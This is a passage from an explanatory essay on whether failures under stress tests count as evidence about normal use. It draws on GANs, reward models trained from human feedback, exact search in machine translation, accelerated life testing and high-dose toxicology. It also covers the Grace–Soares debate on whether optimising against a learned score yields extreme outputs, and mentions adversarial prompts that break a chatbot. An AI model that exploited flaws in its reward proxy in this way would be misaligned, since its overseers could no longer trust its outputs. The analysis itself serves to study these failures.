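# When a failure found under crippled or adversarial conditions is evidence about a learning system in normal use

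## Generative models and the parts that experimenters freeze or mistune

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as faces from photographs of faces or paragraphs from written text. Current generative models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Researchers who want to understand these models often make them fail on purpose. They stop one part from learning, choose settings that nobody would use in practice, or search for the input that gives the worst result. Such failures are easy to produce, but it is harder to determine what they show about the same model in normal use.

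The image generator StyleGAN3 ordinarily produces pictures that are plainly faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed volunteers a mix of StyleGAN3 faces and real photographs and asked whether each face was real. Volunteers of ordinary ability, without training, caught only 30 to 31 per cent of the generated faces. "Super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, caught 41 per cent. These figures are not a success rate for StyleGAN3's raw output, because the researchers chose which faces to show (one person, roughly front-facing, no hats or glasses). They also easily found flawed faces for a training exercise, including one with three incisors instead of four. Newer generators do at least as well. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*,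 participants identified ChatGPT's faces as synthetic only about 20 per cent of the time.

Now take a network that gives an image a "face" score, and look for the image with the highest score of all. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the usual method. The experimenter holds the network's parameters still and changes the image $x$ instead, moving every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the score $f(x)$:

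$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes such a search on a model that predicts brain activity, scoring images by the predicted response of a face-selective brain area. The highest-scoring image scored roughly four times as high as a portrait photograph. The researchers warn that the high score does not make the image a face "in any everyday sense", although a viewer can partly read it as one.

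Other searches vary in how face-like their results are. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) reports that images from a search without any constraint towards naturalness often show fine, high-frequency patterns and unnatural colours. Yet *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reports a search that limited the overall size of the pixel values, and the researchers took its result as confirmation that one unit of their network had learned the concept of a face. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) describes tuning StyleGAN3 images to tell rival models apart, with an added term from a face detector that cut the score sharply whenever an image stopped looking like a face.

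The convincing faces and the strange maximum are evidence about different networks. Gray's volunteers looked at what a generator produces in normal use. The fourfold score came from a network that measures images and that nobody uses to produce portraits. Someone who wants plausible faces learns little from the second result, but someone who plans to have a computer search for whatever a network scores highest should worry about it a good deal. Readers of Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay on the risks of advanced AI, were divided over which of these viewpoints to take. To say more, we need to know which parts these systems have and what each part does during training.

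### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, called the noise, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the image is real rather than generated. Creswell, White and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, repeat the common comparison of the generator to an art forger and the discriminator to an art expert. They stress that the generator has no direct access to real images, so it learns about them only through the discriminator's scores.

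One round of training runs like this:

1. Draw fresh noise and pass it through the generator to get a batch of synthetic images.
2. Hold the generator fixed. Show the discriminator both synthetic and real images, and adjust its parameters so that it separates them better.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed. Adjust the generator's parameters so that the discriminator gives its images higher scores.

The round then repeats many times. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) used 200,000 rounds, each with five discriminator updates, for toy problems in which all the data lay on a straight line.

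"Better" in step 2 means a lower loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The discriminator's loss is

$$J_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over noise in the second. The first term is small when real images score near 1, the second when synthetic images score near 0. For a fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator, and Creswell and colleagues give its formula:

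$$D^{*}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

The two quantities on the right are the probability densities of the image $x$ among real data and among the generator's output. If the generator matched the real data perfectly, the best discriminator would return 0.5 for every image.

A discriminator's score reflects how real photographs differ from one particular generator's output at one moment in training, not how much an image looks like a face. The loss does not directly constrain the score for images that come from neither source. The mismatch also appears on ordinary images. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran StyleGAN3's finished discriminator on the real face photographs from its own training set. Scores rose with brightness and redness, and many of the top-scoring pictures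 showed pink hair, which is rare in the training set. Human raters classed none of the 100 highest-scoring faces as Black, while Black faces formed the largest group among the lowest 100.

For step 3 there are two generator losses in the literature, and the difference between them has caused a surprising amount of confusion. The minimax loss is

$$J_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

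and the non-saturating loss is

$$J_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log D(G(z))\right]$$

The minimax loss and the non-saturating loss both fall as the discriminator's score for synthetic images rises, so they push the generator in the same direction, but with different strength. If the discriminator computes a raw score $a$ and maps it to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, $D = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, then the slope with respect to $a$ is $-D$ for the minimax loss and $-(1 - D)$ for the non-saturating loss. The minimax loss therefore gives the generator almost no guidance early in training, when its images are worst. At that stage $D$ might be 0.01, which makes the size of the slope 0.01 for the minimax loss and 0.99 for the non-saturating loss.

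Critics of "standard GANs" emphasized this vanishing signal. Fedus and colleagues replied that many of the criticisms apply only to the minimax version, which the original 2014 paper used for its theoretical analysis. That paper recommended the non-saturating loss for practical work and used it in its published experiments. Most later implementations also used it, so the failure was real but occurred in a version that few people trained.

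### Diffusion models and language models

In the textbook *Generative Models*, Lu (2026) calls diffusion models the driving force behind today's state-of-the-art generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a known amount of random noise into a real image, and the network estimates that noise from the result. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. The amount of noise ranges from faint grain to near-total static. To make a new image, the user starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a clean picture remains. This basic form has no discriminator that must keep pace with the network, because the correct answer in each training example is the noise the program added.

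A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. After "the cup fell off the", it might give "table" 0.5, "shelf" 0.2, and divide the rest among tens of thousands of others. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. Because each token is drawn at random, an ordinary reply is a sample from the model's distribution and need not be the most probable text. In the first stage of training, the model processes a great deal of existing writing, and each update raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

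### Training from human feedback

After this first stage, a language model can continue text but may not answer people well, so many developers train it further on human judgements. They start with a model often called the reference model. People choose which of two replies to the same prompt they prefer, and the developers use these choices to train a separate network, the reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$ that predicts how highly people would rate the reply.

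The policy, $\pi$, is the copy of the starting model that training now changes. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Left at that, the policy could move anywhere the score led it. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of the starting model, so that training maximises

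$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. It is zero when the policy and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assign the same probabilities. A reply that is a thousand times more probable under the policy than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ adds $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, multiplied by the probability that the policy writes it. The developers choose $\beta$, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

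The KL penalty is there because the reward model's score is a proxy, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. He adds that a heavier penalty gives some protection against over-optimizing the proxy, though training may then need more steps. The reward model resembles a GAN's discriminator, since in both cases one network is trained to raise the score another gives it. But the discriminator keeps training alongside the generator, whereas in the usual recipe for human feedback the reward model is finished before the policy starts to train.

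### Normal use and stress conditions

Normal use means training and running a system with the parts, settings and inputs that its developers and users choose in practice. A stress condition is a deliberate departure from normal use, made to produce or expose a failure. The same operation can be normal use for one system and a stress condition for another, depending on how people usually train and run each system.

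Freezing part of a learning system means stopping all updates to it while another part keeps training, much as a spam filter's maker might stop updating it while spammers keep rewording their messages. This can be normal use, as when a chatbot is trained with a fixed reward model. In ordinary GAN training, each network is held fixed briefly while the other is updated, and Creswell and colleagues note that a discriminator "may be frozen" once it is optimal while the generator continues training. The frozen-discriminator experiment departs from ordinary GAN training because it stops the discriminator permanently, rather than briefly, while the generator keeps training.

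Experimenters can also leave every part working but set a hyperparameter badly. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose rather than one the system learns from data, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the weight $\beta$, or the number of discriminator updates per generator update. Fedus and colleagues varied the number of discriminator updates and found that non-saturating GANs did worse with 100 per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. A variant with an extra term that restrains how steeply the discriminator's output changes handled the large numbers better. Every user has to pick a value for this setting, and the possible values range gradually from sensible to absurd, with no obvious point where normal use ends.

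An experimenter can search for bad inputs or outputs without changing even the system's settings. A software tester does this by typing stranger and stranger entries into a web form until the page crashes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took a trained network that misread fewer than 1 per cent of handwritten digits. They started from random pixels and repeatedly altered them at random, each time keeping the images the network scored highest as a given digit. In fewer than 50 generations they had images that looked nothing like digits to a person but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The same method was less successful against a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was about 22 per cent, although for 45 of the classes the search still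 found images above 99 per cent.

Once a discriminator stops learning, its scoring of images is fixed, and every further update to the generator is a step in a search for images that score well. Training a policy against a fixed reward model is the same kind of search, except that a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model.

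## How a failure under stress can be evidence about normal use

A failure under a stress condition can support three kinds of claims. An existence claim is that some input or setting makes the system fail. A dependence claim is that the system works only because a certain part or setting is in place. A rate claim is that the system fails with a certain frequency in normal use. For example, if a car radio goes silent when its fuse is removed, this shows that the radio can fail and that it depends on the fuse, but not how often fuses blow.

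### What each claim needs

One example is enough to support an existence claim, if other people can reproduce it and agree that it is a failure. The noise images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's network labelled as digits met this standard, although nobody expects such images among real handwritten digits.

To test whether a system depends on a part, the experimenter has to run it with and without that part, keep everything else the same, and check that the failure appears only when the part is missing. Even if it does, some doubt remains, because another part might have done the same job, or removing the part might have disturbed something else.

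A rate claim needs to take account of how often each condition occurs. If $F$ is a failure and $c$ runs over all the conditions the system meets in normal use, then

$$P(F) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(F \mid c)$$

Each condition contributes its own frequency multiplied by the chance of failure when it occurs. Here is an invented example for a chatbot:

| Condition | Share of requests | Chance of failure | Contribution to the overall rate |
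|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | about 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| Unusual requests | about 2% | 3% | 0.06% |
| One strange prompt found by a tester | 0.0001% | 95% | 0.000095% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.158 per cent. A stress test measures the 95 per cent failure rate in the last row, but that row accounts for fewer than one in a thousand of the failures, so eliminating failures on the strange prompt would leave the overall rate almost unchanged.

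### Failures that good and bad systems share

A stress test might still reveal something about the other rows, if the systems that fail it also tend to be the ones that fail in ordinary use. Call a system unsound if it fails unacceptably often in normal use, and sound otherwise. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a stress failure $E$ on the odds that a system is unsound:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsound} \mid E)}{P(\text{sound} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{unsound})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{unsound})}{P(E \mid \text{sound})}$$

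The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that one system in five is unsound, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that unsound systems fail the stress test 95 per cent of the time. If sound systems also fail it 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 and the probability that a failing system is unsound stays at 20 per cent, however dramatic the failure looks. If sound systems fail only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 83 per cent. If they fail 80 per cent of the time, it rises only to 23 per cent. So if every GAN would show a certain failure once its discriminator stopped learning, we can't use that failure to tell a good GAN from a bad one.

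The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a related demand, which she calls severe testing. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the test must have had a high probability of giving a less favourable result if the hypothesis were false. When a system fails a stress test, the result agrees with the hypothesis that the system is unsound, because unsound systems are expected to fail. But if sound systems fail the same test 95 per cent of the time, the test does not meet the second requirement and has hardly tested the hypothesis.

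How severe a test is depends on the exact claim. In one of Mayo's examples, someone takes 100 temperature readings from a body of water and gets an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150, the average would be below 152 about 98 per cent of the time, so the claim that the mean exceeds 150 has passed a severe test. For the claim that it exceeds 151 the corresponding figure is 84 per cent, and for 153 it is 16 per cent. Similarly, one run of a stress experiment can severely test the claim that a system can fail while barely testing the claim that it fails often.

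Mayo also objects to relying on likelihood ratios alone, because a ratio compares two hypotheses and may leave out others. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so "90 per cent of swans are white" has infinitely better support than that hypothesis, but one swan is a very weak test of the 90 per cent figure. It is easy to make the same mistake by inferring from a stress failure that a system is fragile in everyday use. The failure refutes "this system never fails under any condition", but it fits equally well with a system that breaks under that stress and almost nowhere else.

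How hard the experimenter looked also matters. Suppose each setting of a sound system has a 5 per cent chance of producing an apparent failure by luck, and an experimenter tries 50 settings and publishes the worst. The chance of finding at least one failure is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent. Mayo counts this high chance against the finding, while many Bayesians deny that a test's severity should affect how anyone weighs data already in hand. The two approaches can still agree in this example if a Bayesian takes the data to be "a search over 50 settings found a failure". That result is likely whether or not the system is sound, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

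### Accelerated life testing

Engineers routinely test parts under stress to predict how long they will last in normal use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a satellite's builders, who may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. To get results in time, engineers run parts hotter, at higher voltage or more often than customers will. The simplest method is to remove idle time. A washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week would have a median life of about 10 months at 112 loads a week, if its life depends only on the number of loads. A toaster would need time to cool between cycles, because built-up heat could change how many cycles it survives.

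Temperature requires a formula. Many electronic parts fail through slow chemical or physical changes that speed up with heat, and engineers commonly use the Arrhenius relationship to describe by how much. The acceleration factor, which is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents, is

$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{stress}}}\right)\right]$$

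Here $E_a$ is the activation energy, which sets how strongly the process responds to temperature, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ electronvolts per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvin. For an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, use at 55°C (328.15 K) and testing at 125°C (398.15 K), the calculation is

$$\frac{0.7}{8.617 \times 10^{-5}} \times \left(\frac{1}{328.15} - \frac{1}{398.15}\right) \approx 8123 \times 0.0005358 \approx 4.352, \qquad e^{4.352} \approx 78$$

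A 1,000-hour test in the oven therefore represents almost nine years of use. Chipmakers routinely do this. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives a factor of 77 for the same temperatures and activation energy.

With factors like these, engineers can calculate something close to the sum over conditions. Lis, in *Understanding of Long-Term Stability and Acceleration Factor*, considers a car component that spends 8,400 hours at temperatures from 15°C to 135°C. He converts the time at each temperature into a share of a 300-hour test at 150°C. The 252 hours at 135°C are equivalent to 41 per cent of the test, and the 1,680 hours at 115°C to 99 per cent, because the component spends so much longer there. The total for all temperatures is 325 per cent, so the 300-hour test is too short to cover this use. A 1,000-hour test is just long enough, since the same use is equivalent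 to 98 per cent of it.

This arithmetic requires that the part fail by the same mechanism under stress as in normal use, and that the engineer know the law connecting the two stress levels. NASA includes the first condition in its description of accelerated testing for semiconductors, in which higher stress produces the failures of normal use sooner.

Escobar and Meeker describe a case that did not meet this requirement. Engineers tested light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. At the harshest combination, 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new kind of failure appeared. When they included those data, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use, but the analysis worked once they left those data out.

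Small errors in the law can also change the factor a lot. In the calculation above, an activation energy of 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers the factor from 78 to 42, and 0.8 raises it to 145. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who accepted factors of about 10 but thought that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". By that standard, the industry's routine factor of 78 is doubtful. Experimenters also seldom have data from close to normal conditions to check whether the law still holds there.

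In other tests, engineers heat and shake a product until something breaks, find the cause, and judge whether the same failure could happen to a customer, without trying to calculate a lifetime. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes this as a widely accepted way to find weaknesses. It adds that using such tests to demonstrate reliability requires further assumptions about a single dominant mechanism. Meeker later listed predicting a product's life from such a test as a pitfall. Even the search for weaknesses can waste effort. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly project to remove a failure that would never have occurred in actual use.

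### High-dose animal tests

Toxicologists extrapolate much further than engineers, and the law they rely on is less certain. In a typical cancer test, groups of 50 rats or mice of each sex receive a chemical for two years. If a dose gave cancer to one animal in a thousand, a group of 50 would most likely show no cases, so testers use high doses. The usual ceiling is the maximum tolerated dose. Under the standard definition, given by Gold, Slone and Ames, this is the highest dose that should not shorten the animals' lives through causes other than tumours, or reduce their weight by more than 10 per cent.

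Ames and Gold (1990), in *Chemical carcinogenesis*, argued that the high dose itself caused many of the tumours. Of the chemicals tested in both rats and mice, 212 of 350 synthetic ones and 37 of 77 natural ones had caused cancer. Ames and Gold proposed that doses close to the toxic level kill cells, that other cells divide to replace them, and that division can turn ordinary DNA damage into permanent mutations before the cell repairs it. This mechanism would not operate at doses too low to kill cells, and human doses are often hundreds of thousands of times below those that affect rodents. They also cited an analysis of 52 tests in which more than two-thirds of the carcinogenic effects would have gone undetected at half the maximum dose.

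The test may also have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *New views on the hypothesis of respiratory cancer risk from soluble nickel* reports Gaylor's estimate that, with about 200 animals per group, about 92 per cent of all chemicals would test positive at the maximum tolerated dose. Suppose a fifth of chemicals cause cancer at the doses people receive. Even if the test caught all of them, it would also have to flag 90 per cent of the harmless ones to reach 92 per cent overall, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

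A National Research Council committee found evidence for and against Ames and Gold's mechanism (*Issues in Risk Assessment*, 1993). In analyses of 130 chemicals, most of the carcinogens had produced tumours in organs that also showed chronic damage. But many of the same chemicals damaged other organs without causing tumours there, and some caused tumours in organs without visible damage. In mice given 2-acetylaminofluorene, bladder tumours rose faster than the dose at high doses, as the mechanism would predict, while liver tumours appeared to rise linearly over the whole range. The committee left the general question open. Its evidence suggests that anyone who attributes tumours to the high dose must show this for each chemical and organ, and cannot use it as a blanket reason to dismiss high-dose tests.

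Regulators have to choose a rule in the meantime. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's cancer guidelines, assessors who cannot determine the mechanism extrapolate in a straight line by default. The choice has large consequences. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to 50 per cent of animals at the test dose and people receive a thousandth of that dose. A straight line predicts a risk of 0.05 per cent. If risk instead rises with the square of the dose, the prediction is 0.00005 per cent, a thousand times lower. At half the test dose, the two predictions are 25 and 12.5 per cent, a difference of about six animals in a group of 50.

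### Four checks

These disputes suggest four checks for a learning system that has failed under stress. The first is a sweep, in which an experimenter repeats the run at many settings between the extreme and the normal one. If the failure shrinks but is still present at normal settings, it bears directly on normal use. If it vanishes well before the normal setting, the extreme run is poor evidence about normal use. Fedus and colleagues did a short sweep when they varied the number of discriminator updates. Like experiments on small groups of rats, sweeps can miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in a thousand normal runs will usually not appear in a few dozen.

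Identifying the mechanism helps to settle whether the extreme and normal cases are comparable. For example, male rats developed bladder tumours when the sweetener saccharin made up several per cent of their diet, and in 1981 the US government listed it as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in humans. Later studies traced the tumours to conditions in rat urine, including crystals or other solids that damaged the bladder lining and made its cells multiply. Reviewers did not expect the same conditions in people. The National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fifteenth Edition* records that saccharin came off the list for this reason and because no human data suggested a hazard.

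The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* disputes the decision. It notes that the programme's scientific advisers had voted 4 to 3 against removal in 1997, and it cites animal studies that found tumours in the lungs, ovaries and other organs. A mechanism in the bladder cannot explain tumours outside the bladder. Likewise, an explanation of one failure in a learning system covers only failures that arise in the same way.

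An experimenter can test whether a failure depends on a missing part by restoring that part, such as by unfreezing a network or resetting a hyperparameter, while leaving everything else unchanged. If the failure goes away, an accidental fault elsewhere in the experiment becomes a less likely explanation. If it persists, either the cause lies elsewhere or the damage remains after the cause is removed. Toxicologists ran a similar test on ethyl acrylate, a chemical used to make paints and latex, by stopping the doses partway through. Tumours in the forestomach appeared only if doses strong enough to keep the cells of its lining multiplying had continued for more than six months.

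Finally, researchers can look for the same failure among ordinary users and in ordinary training runs, which provides the most direct evidence for a rate claim. The EPA generally prefers good human data to animal data for a similar reason, though it warns that a study with no positive findings may have been too small to detect an effect. If $n$ independent uses produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so 3,000 uses without a failure put that limit at about one in a thousand. For failures too rare to sample in this way, researchers need forecasts instead. They also need to check that the field failure has the same cause as the one in the laboratory, since a chatbot can produce nonsense for many unrelated reasons.

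### When someone chooses the condition

The sum over conditions gives little weight to anything rare, which is a mistake when an adversary decides which condition occurs. A house with nine locked windows and one open window is not 90 per cent secure against a burglar who walks around it. For an adversary who can bring about any condition in a set $A$, the relevant quantity is

$$\max_{c \in A} P(F \mid c)$$

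and the natural frequency $P(c)$ has dropped out. In the chatbot example, the strange prompt makes up one request in a million and has almost no effect on the overall rate of 0.158 per cent. Someone who knows the prompt can type it on purpose and succeed 95 per cent of the time. If that person posts it online, other people will copy it, and last month's estimate of its frequency will be out of date.

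Optimisation can have the same effect without any hostile intent. A program that searches for inputs a network scores highly will move towards those that the network wrongly scores highly, if the search can reach them. Nguyen and colleagues' search soon reached its false digits, although a random sample of handwriting would practically never contain one. Rare conditions also matter when a system is used at large scale. A chatbot that answers a billion requests would meet the one-in-a-million prompt about a thousand times and fail on roughly 950 of them.

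A likelihood ratio of 1 is also less reassuring here. If one cheap tool opens every lock on the market, seeing it open a particular lock helps someone decide whether to leave gold behind any of them, even though it does not help a buyer choose between brands.

In worst-case reasoning, it is hard to decide what belongs in $A$. If the set includes every conceivable input and setting, nearly every system fails and would have to be rejected. A stranger using a chatbot can choose the prompt but cannot freeze part of the model during training or change its learning rate. Failures caused by such training changes matter in the worst case only if a developer's mistake, an intruder or an automated search could produce the same condition. The severity of a failure also matters. If one user in 10,000 is hostile and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, hostile users add less than 0.01 percentage points to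 the failure rate. That increase is negligible if the result is a rude reply but serious if it is working instructions for a weapon. For an optimiser, $A$ is limited by how long it searches and by the constraints on its search. A language model trained under a heavy KL penalty may never reach an output that an unrestricted search would find quickly.

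## Searching for the output a model scores highest

### The dispute over the most face-like image

In August 2022 Grace used generated faces to argue that systems which learn from examples seldom leave out an essential part of what they learn. Grace was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had argued that human value is fragile. On this view, if a description of what people want omits just one component, a machine that follows it could create a world nobody would like. Without boredom, for example, the best possible future might be a single pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace replied that a face without a nose doesn't look normal, yet face generators almost never leave out the nose. Grace showed eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, without picking the best ones, and recalled one bad failure, a person whose face was neon green goo. A child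 drawing from memory might forget the nose, and an adult listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but Grace did not expect a network trained on plenty of data to make either mistake.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, told readers to wake him when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Readers took him to mean that face generators look reliable only because nobody has searched far enough to find the image with the highest face score.

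Several commenters objected that nobody uses generators that way. One asked why a planning system trained the way face generators are would look for a maximum at all, and argued that its errors should be small, like a face generator's. Another pointed out that diffusion models had largely replaced GANs for making pictures to order, and that more computing power makes their images more realistic without pushing them towards a maximum face score. The point about diffusion models did not quite fit Grace's examples, since the website used a GAN.

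Defenders of Soares replied that the two tasks differ. A face generator succeeds if its pictures resemble typical photographs. People who want an excellent essay or a very profitable business plan need something much better than a typical one, so some part of the system has to score candidates and pick the one with the highest score. That candidate will tend to be one whose score is too high by mistake, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. Suppose $n$ plans are all equally good, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the winning plan's score will be too high by about $1.5\sigma$ if $n$ is 10, $3.2\sigma$ if $n$ is 1,000 and $4.9\sigma$ if $n$ is a million. A longer search in this example raises the winning score without finding a better plan. Real plans differ in quality, so a search also finds real improvements, but if the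 scorer enormously overrates a few plans, a long enough search will find those too.

The commenter who favoured diffusion models suggested that a planner could work the same way. One part would learn what realistic sequences of actions look like, another would score them, and the planner would draw realistic plans that also score well. A defender accepted that this would keep plans realistic but thought it would make them worse, because some of the best plans are unlike anything people have done before. The defender predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, the results would be nightmarish or very hard to get right. Nobody in the exchange reported trying this.

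Two further objections to Grace's analogy apply even without a search for the maximum. People can judge a picture of a face at a glance, but they often can't tell whether a plan will turn out well. The harm from a mistake also differs. One participant guessed that a million pictures from the website would include one or two obvious failures. That rate is harmless for portraits but would not be if each output were an irreversible, high-stakes decision.

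Grace and Soares could both be right, because a face generator differs from a network that scores faces. The practical disagreement is about whether capable planners will produce plans mostly by sampling or mostly by search, and pictures of faces cannot settle that.

### Sampling, the most probable latent point and the highest score

The commenters also meant different things by the most face-like image. The website samples: it draws random numbers and passes them through the generator. One commenter proposed instead to take the generator's most probable input. In StyleGAN2 the input, or latent point, $z$ is a list of 512 numbers, each of which comes from a bell curve centred on zero. Their joint density is

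$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-256} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2\right)$$

which is highest when all 512 numbers are zero. The commenter tried this with a version of StyleGAN2 and posted the result, an ordinary human face.

This does not answer Soares, because the engineers fixed the bell curve before training, and the curve holds no information about which images look like faces. Still, the face is weak evidence in the generator's favour. A random $z$ nearly always lies at a distance of 20 to 25 from zero, so the generator had almost no training near the all-zero point. Yet it produced a normal face there, though this is one image from one model.

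Soares's defenders meant a third operation, the search described earlier, which changes an image to raise the score a fixed discriminator or classifier gives it. Google's DeepDream made such pictures famous in 2015. It repeatedly changes a photograph to strengthen the responses the photograph already produces in some layer of an image classifier, so a patch of cloud that looks faintly like a dog gradually turns into one.

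Porres (2021), in *Discriminator Synthesis*, ran the DeepDream procedure on StyleGAN2 discriminators trained on faces, cats, churches, art nouveau doors or Minecraft scenes. The procedure usually started from a photograph of a face, but could also start from random noise. Porres presented the resulting dreamlike pictures as art. Two of the discriminators, one trained on satellite photographs and one on a painter's work, had begun as copies of the face discriminator. Some of their layers still gave results much like the face discriminator's, so the pictures reflect a network's earlier training as well as its current subject.

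Porres made these pictures by strengthening the responses of intermediate layers, not by maximising the final real-or-fake score, so they are not the test that Soares described. The layers just before that score added little of interest. The searches described earlier, such as the one on a model of the brain's face area, are better evidence. Together, these searches support the claim that networks that give scores can score some images that are not ordinary faces higher than ordinary faces. They don't measure how often a generator goes wrong. One commenter thought that a generator would start to make such images itself if it kept training after its discriminator had stopped, which is a separate prediction that experimenters can test.

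### Exact search in machine translation

One of Soares's defenders remarked that the most probable essay, under a model of human essays, would be one word long. Three years earlier, machine translation researchers had found a more extreme result.

A neural translation model writes one token at a time, as a language model does, but it also reads a source sentence. One possible token is an end marker that closes the translation. Most translation systems of that period searched for the most probable translation instead of drawing tokens at random. They could not check every candidate, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Developers therefore used beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial translations after each token. The number kept is the beam size. A beam size of 1 gives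 greedy search, which takes the most probable token each time.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search guaranteed to find the translation a model scores highest. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. If the program already has a complete translation with probability 0.01, it can safely drop every partial translation below 0.01. This removes enough candidates for the search to finish, although the search is too slow for everyday translation. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences, using a standard English-to-German model.

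| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Sentences where the search missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one, in which the end marker comes first. The share was 47.7 and 41.2 per cent for two other kinds of network, and 25.8 per cent for a larger, stronger one. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

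Part of the reason is that token probabilities multiply. If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. An empty translation with a probability of one in 100,000 would be about ten times as likely.

Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to repair the search by constraining the length of the output. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring translations were only slightly longer than the minimum, so the problem was a general bias towards short outputs. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU on the sentences it could finish, against 37.0 for beam search, though a real system would not know that length in advance.

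Researchers can also move gradually from normal to extreme search by increasing the beam size. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that BLEU peaked at a beam size of 10 for an English–German model and then fell as the translations became too short. The problem therefore begins close to the settings developers use. Because the model stays the same and only the search changes, this is good evidence for the dependence claim that these systems translated well because their search was too weak to find the outputs they scored highest. Stahlberg and Byrne called it "highly unsatisfactory" that a translation system should need "just the right amount of beam search errors". The dependence claim is not a rate claim about normal use, where beam search produced no empty translations on the same sentences.

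### Why the most probable output can be untypical

The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. Eikema and Aziz argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that the empty translations were mostly evidence against choosing the mode, and much weaker evidence against the translation models.

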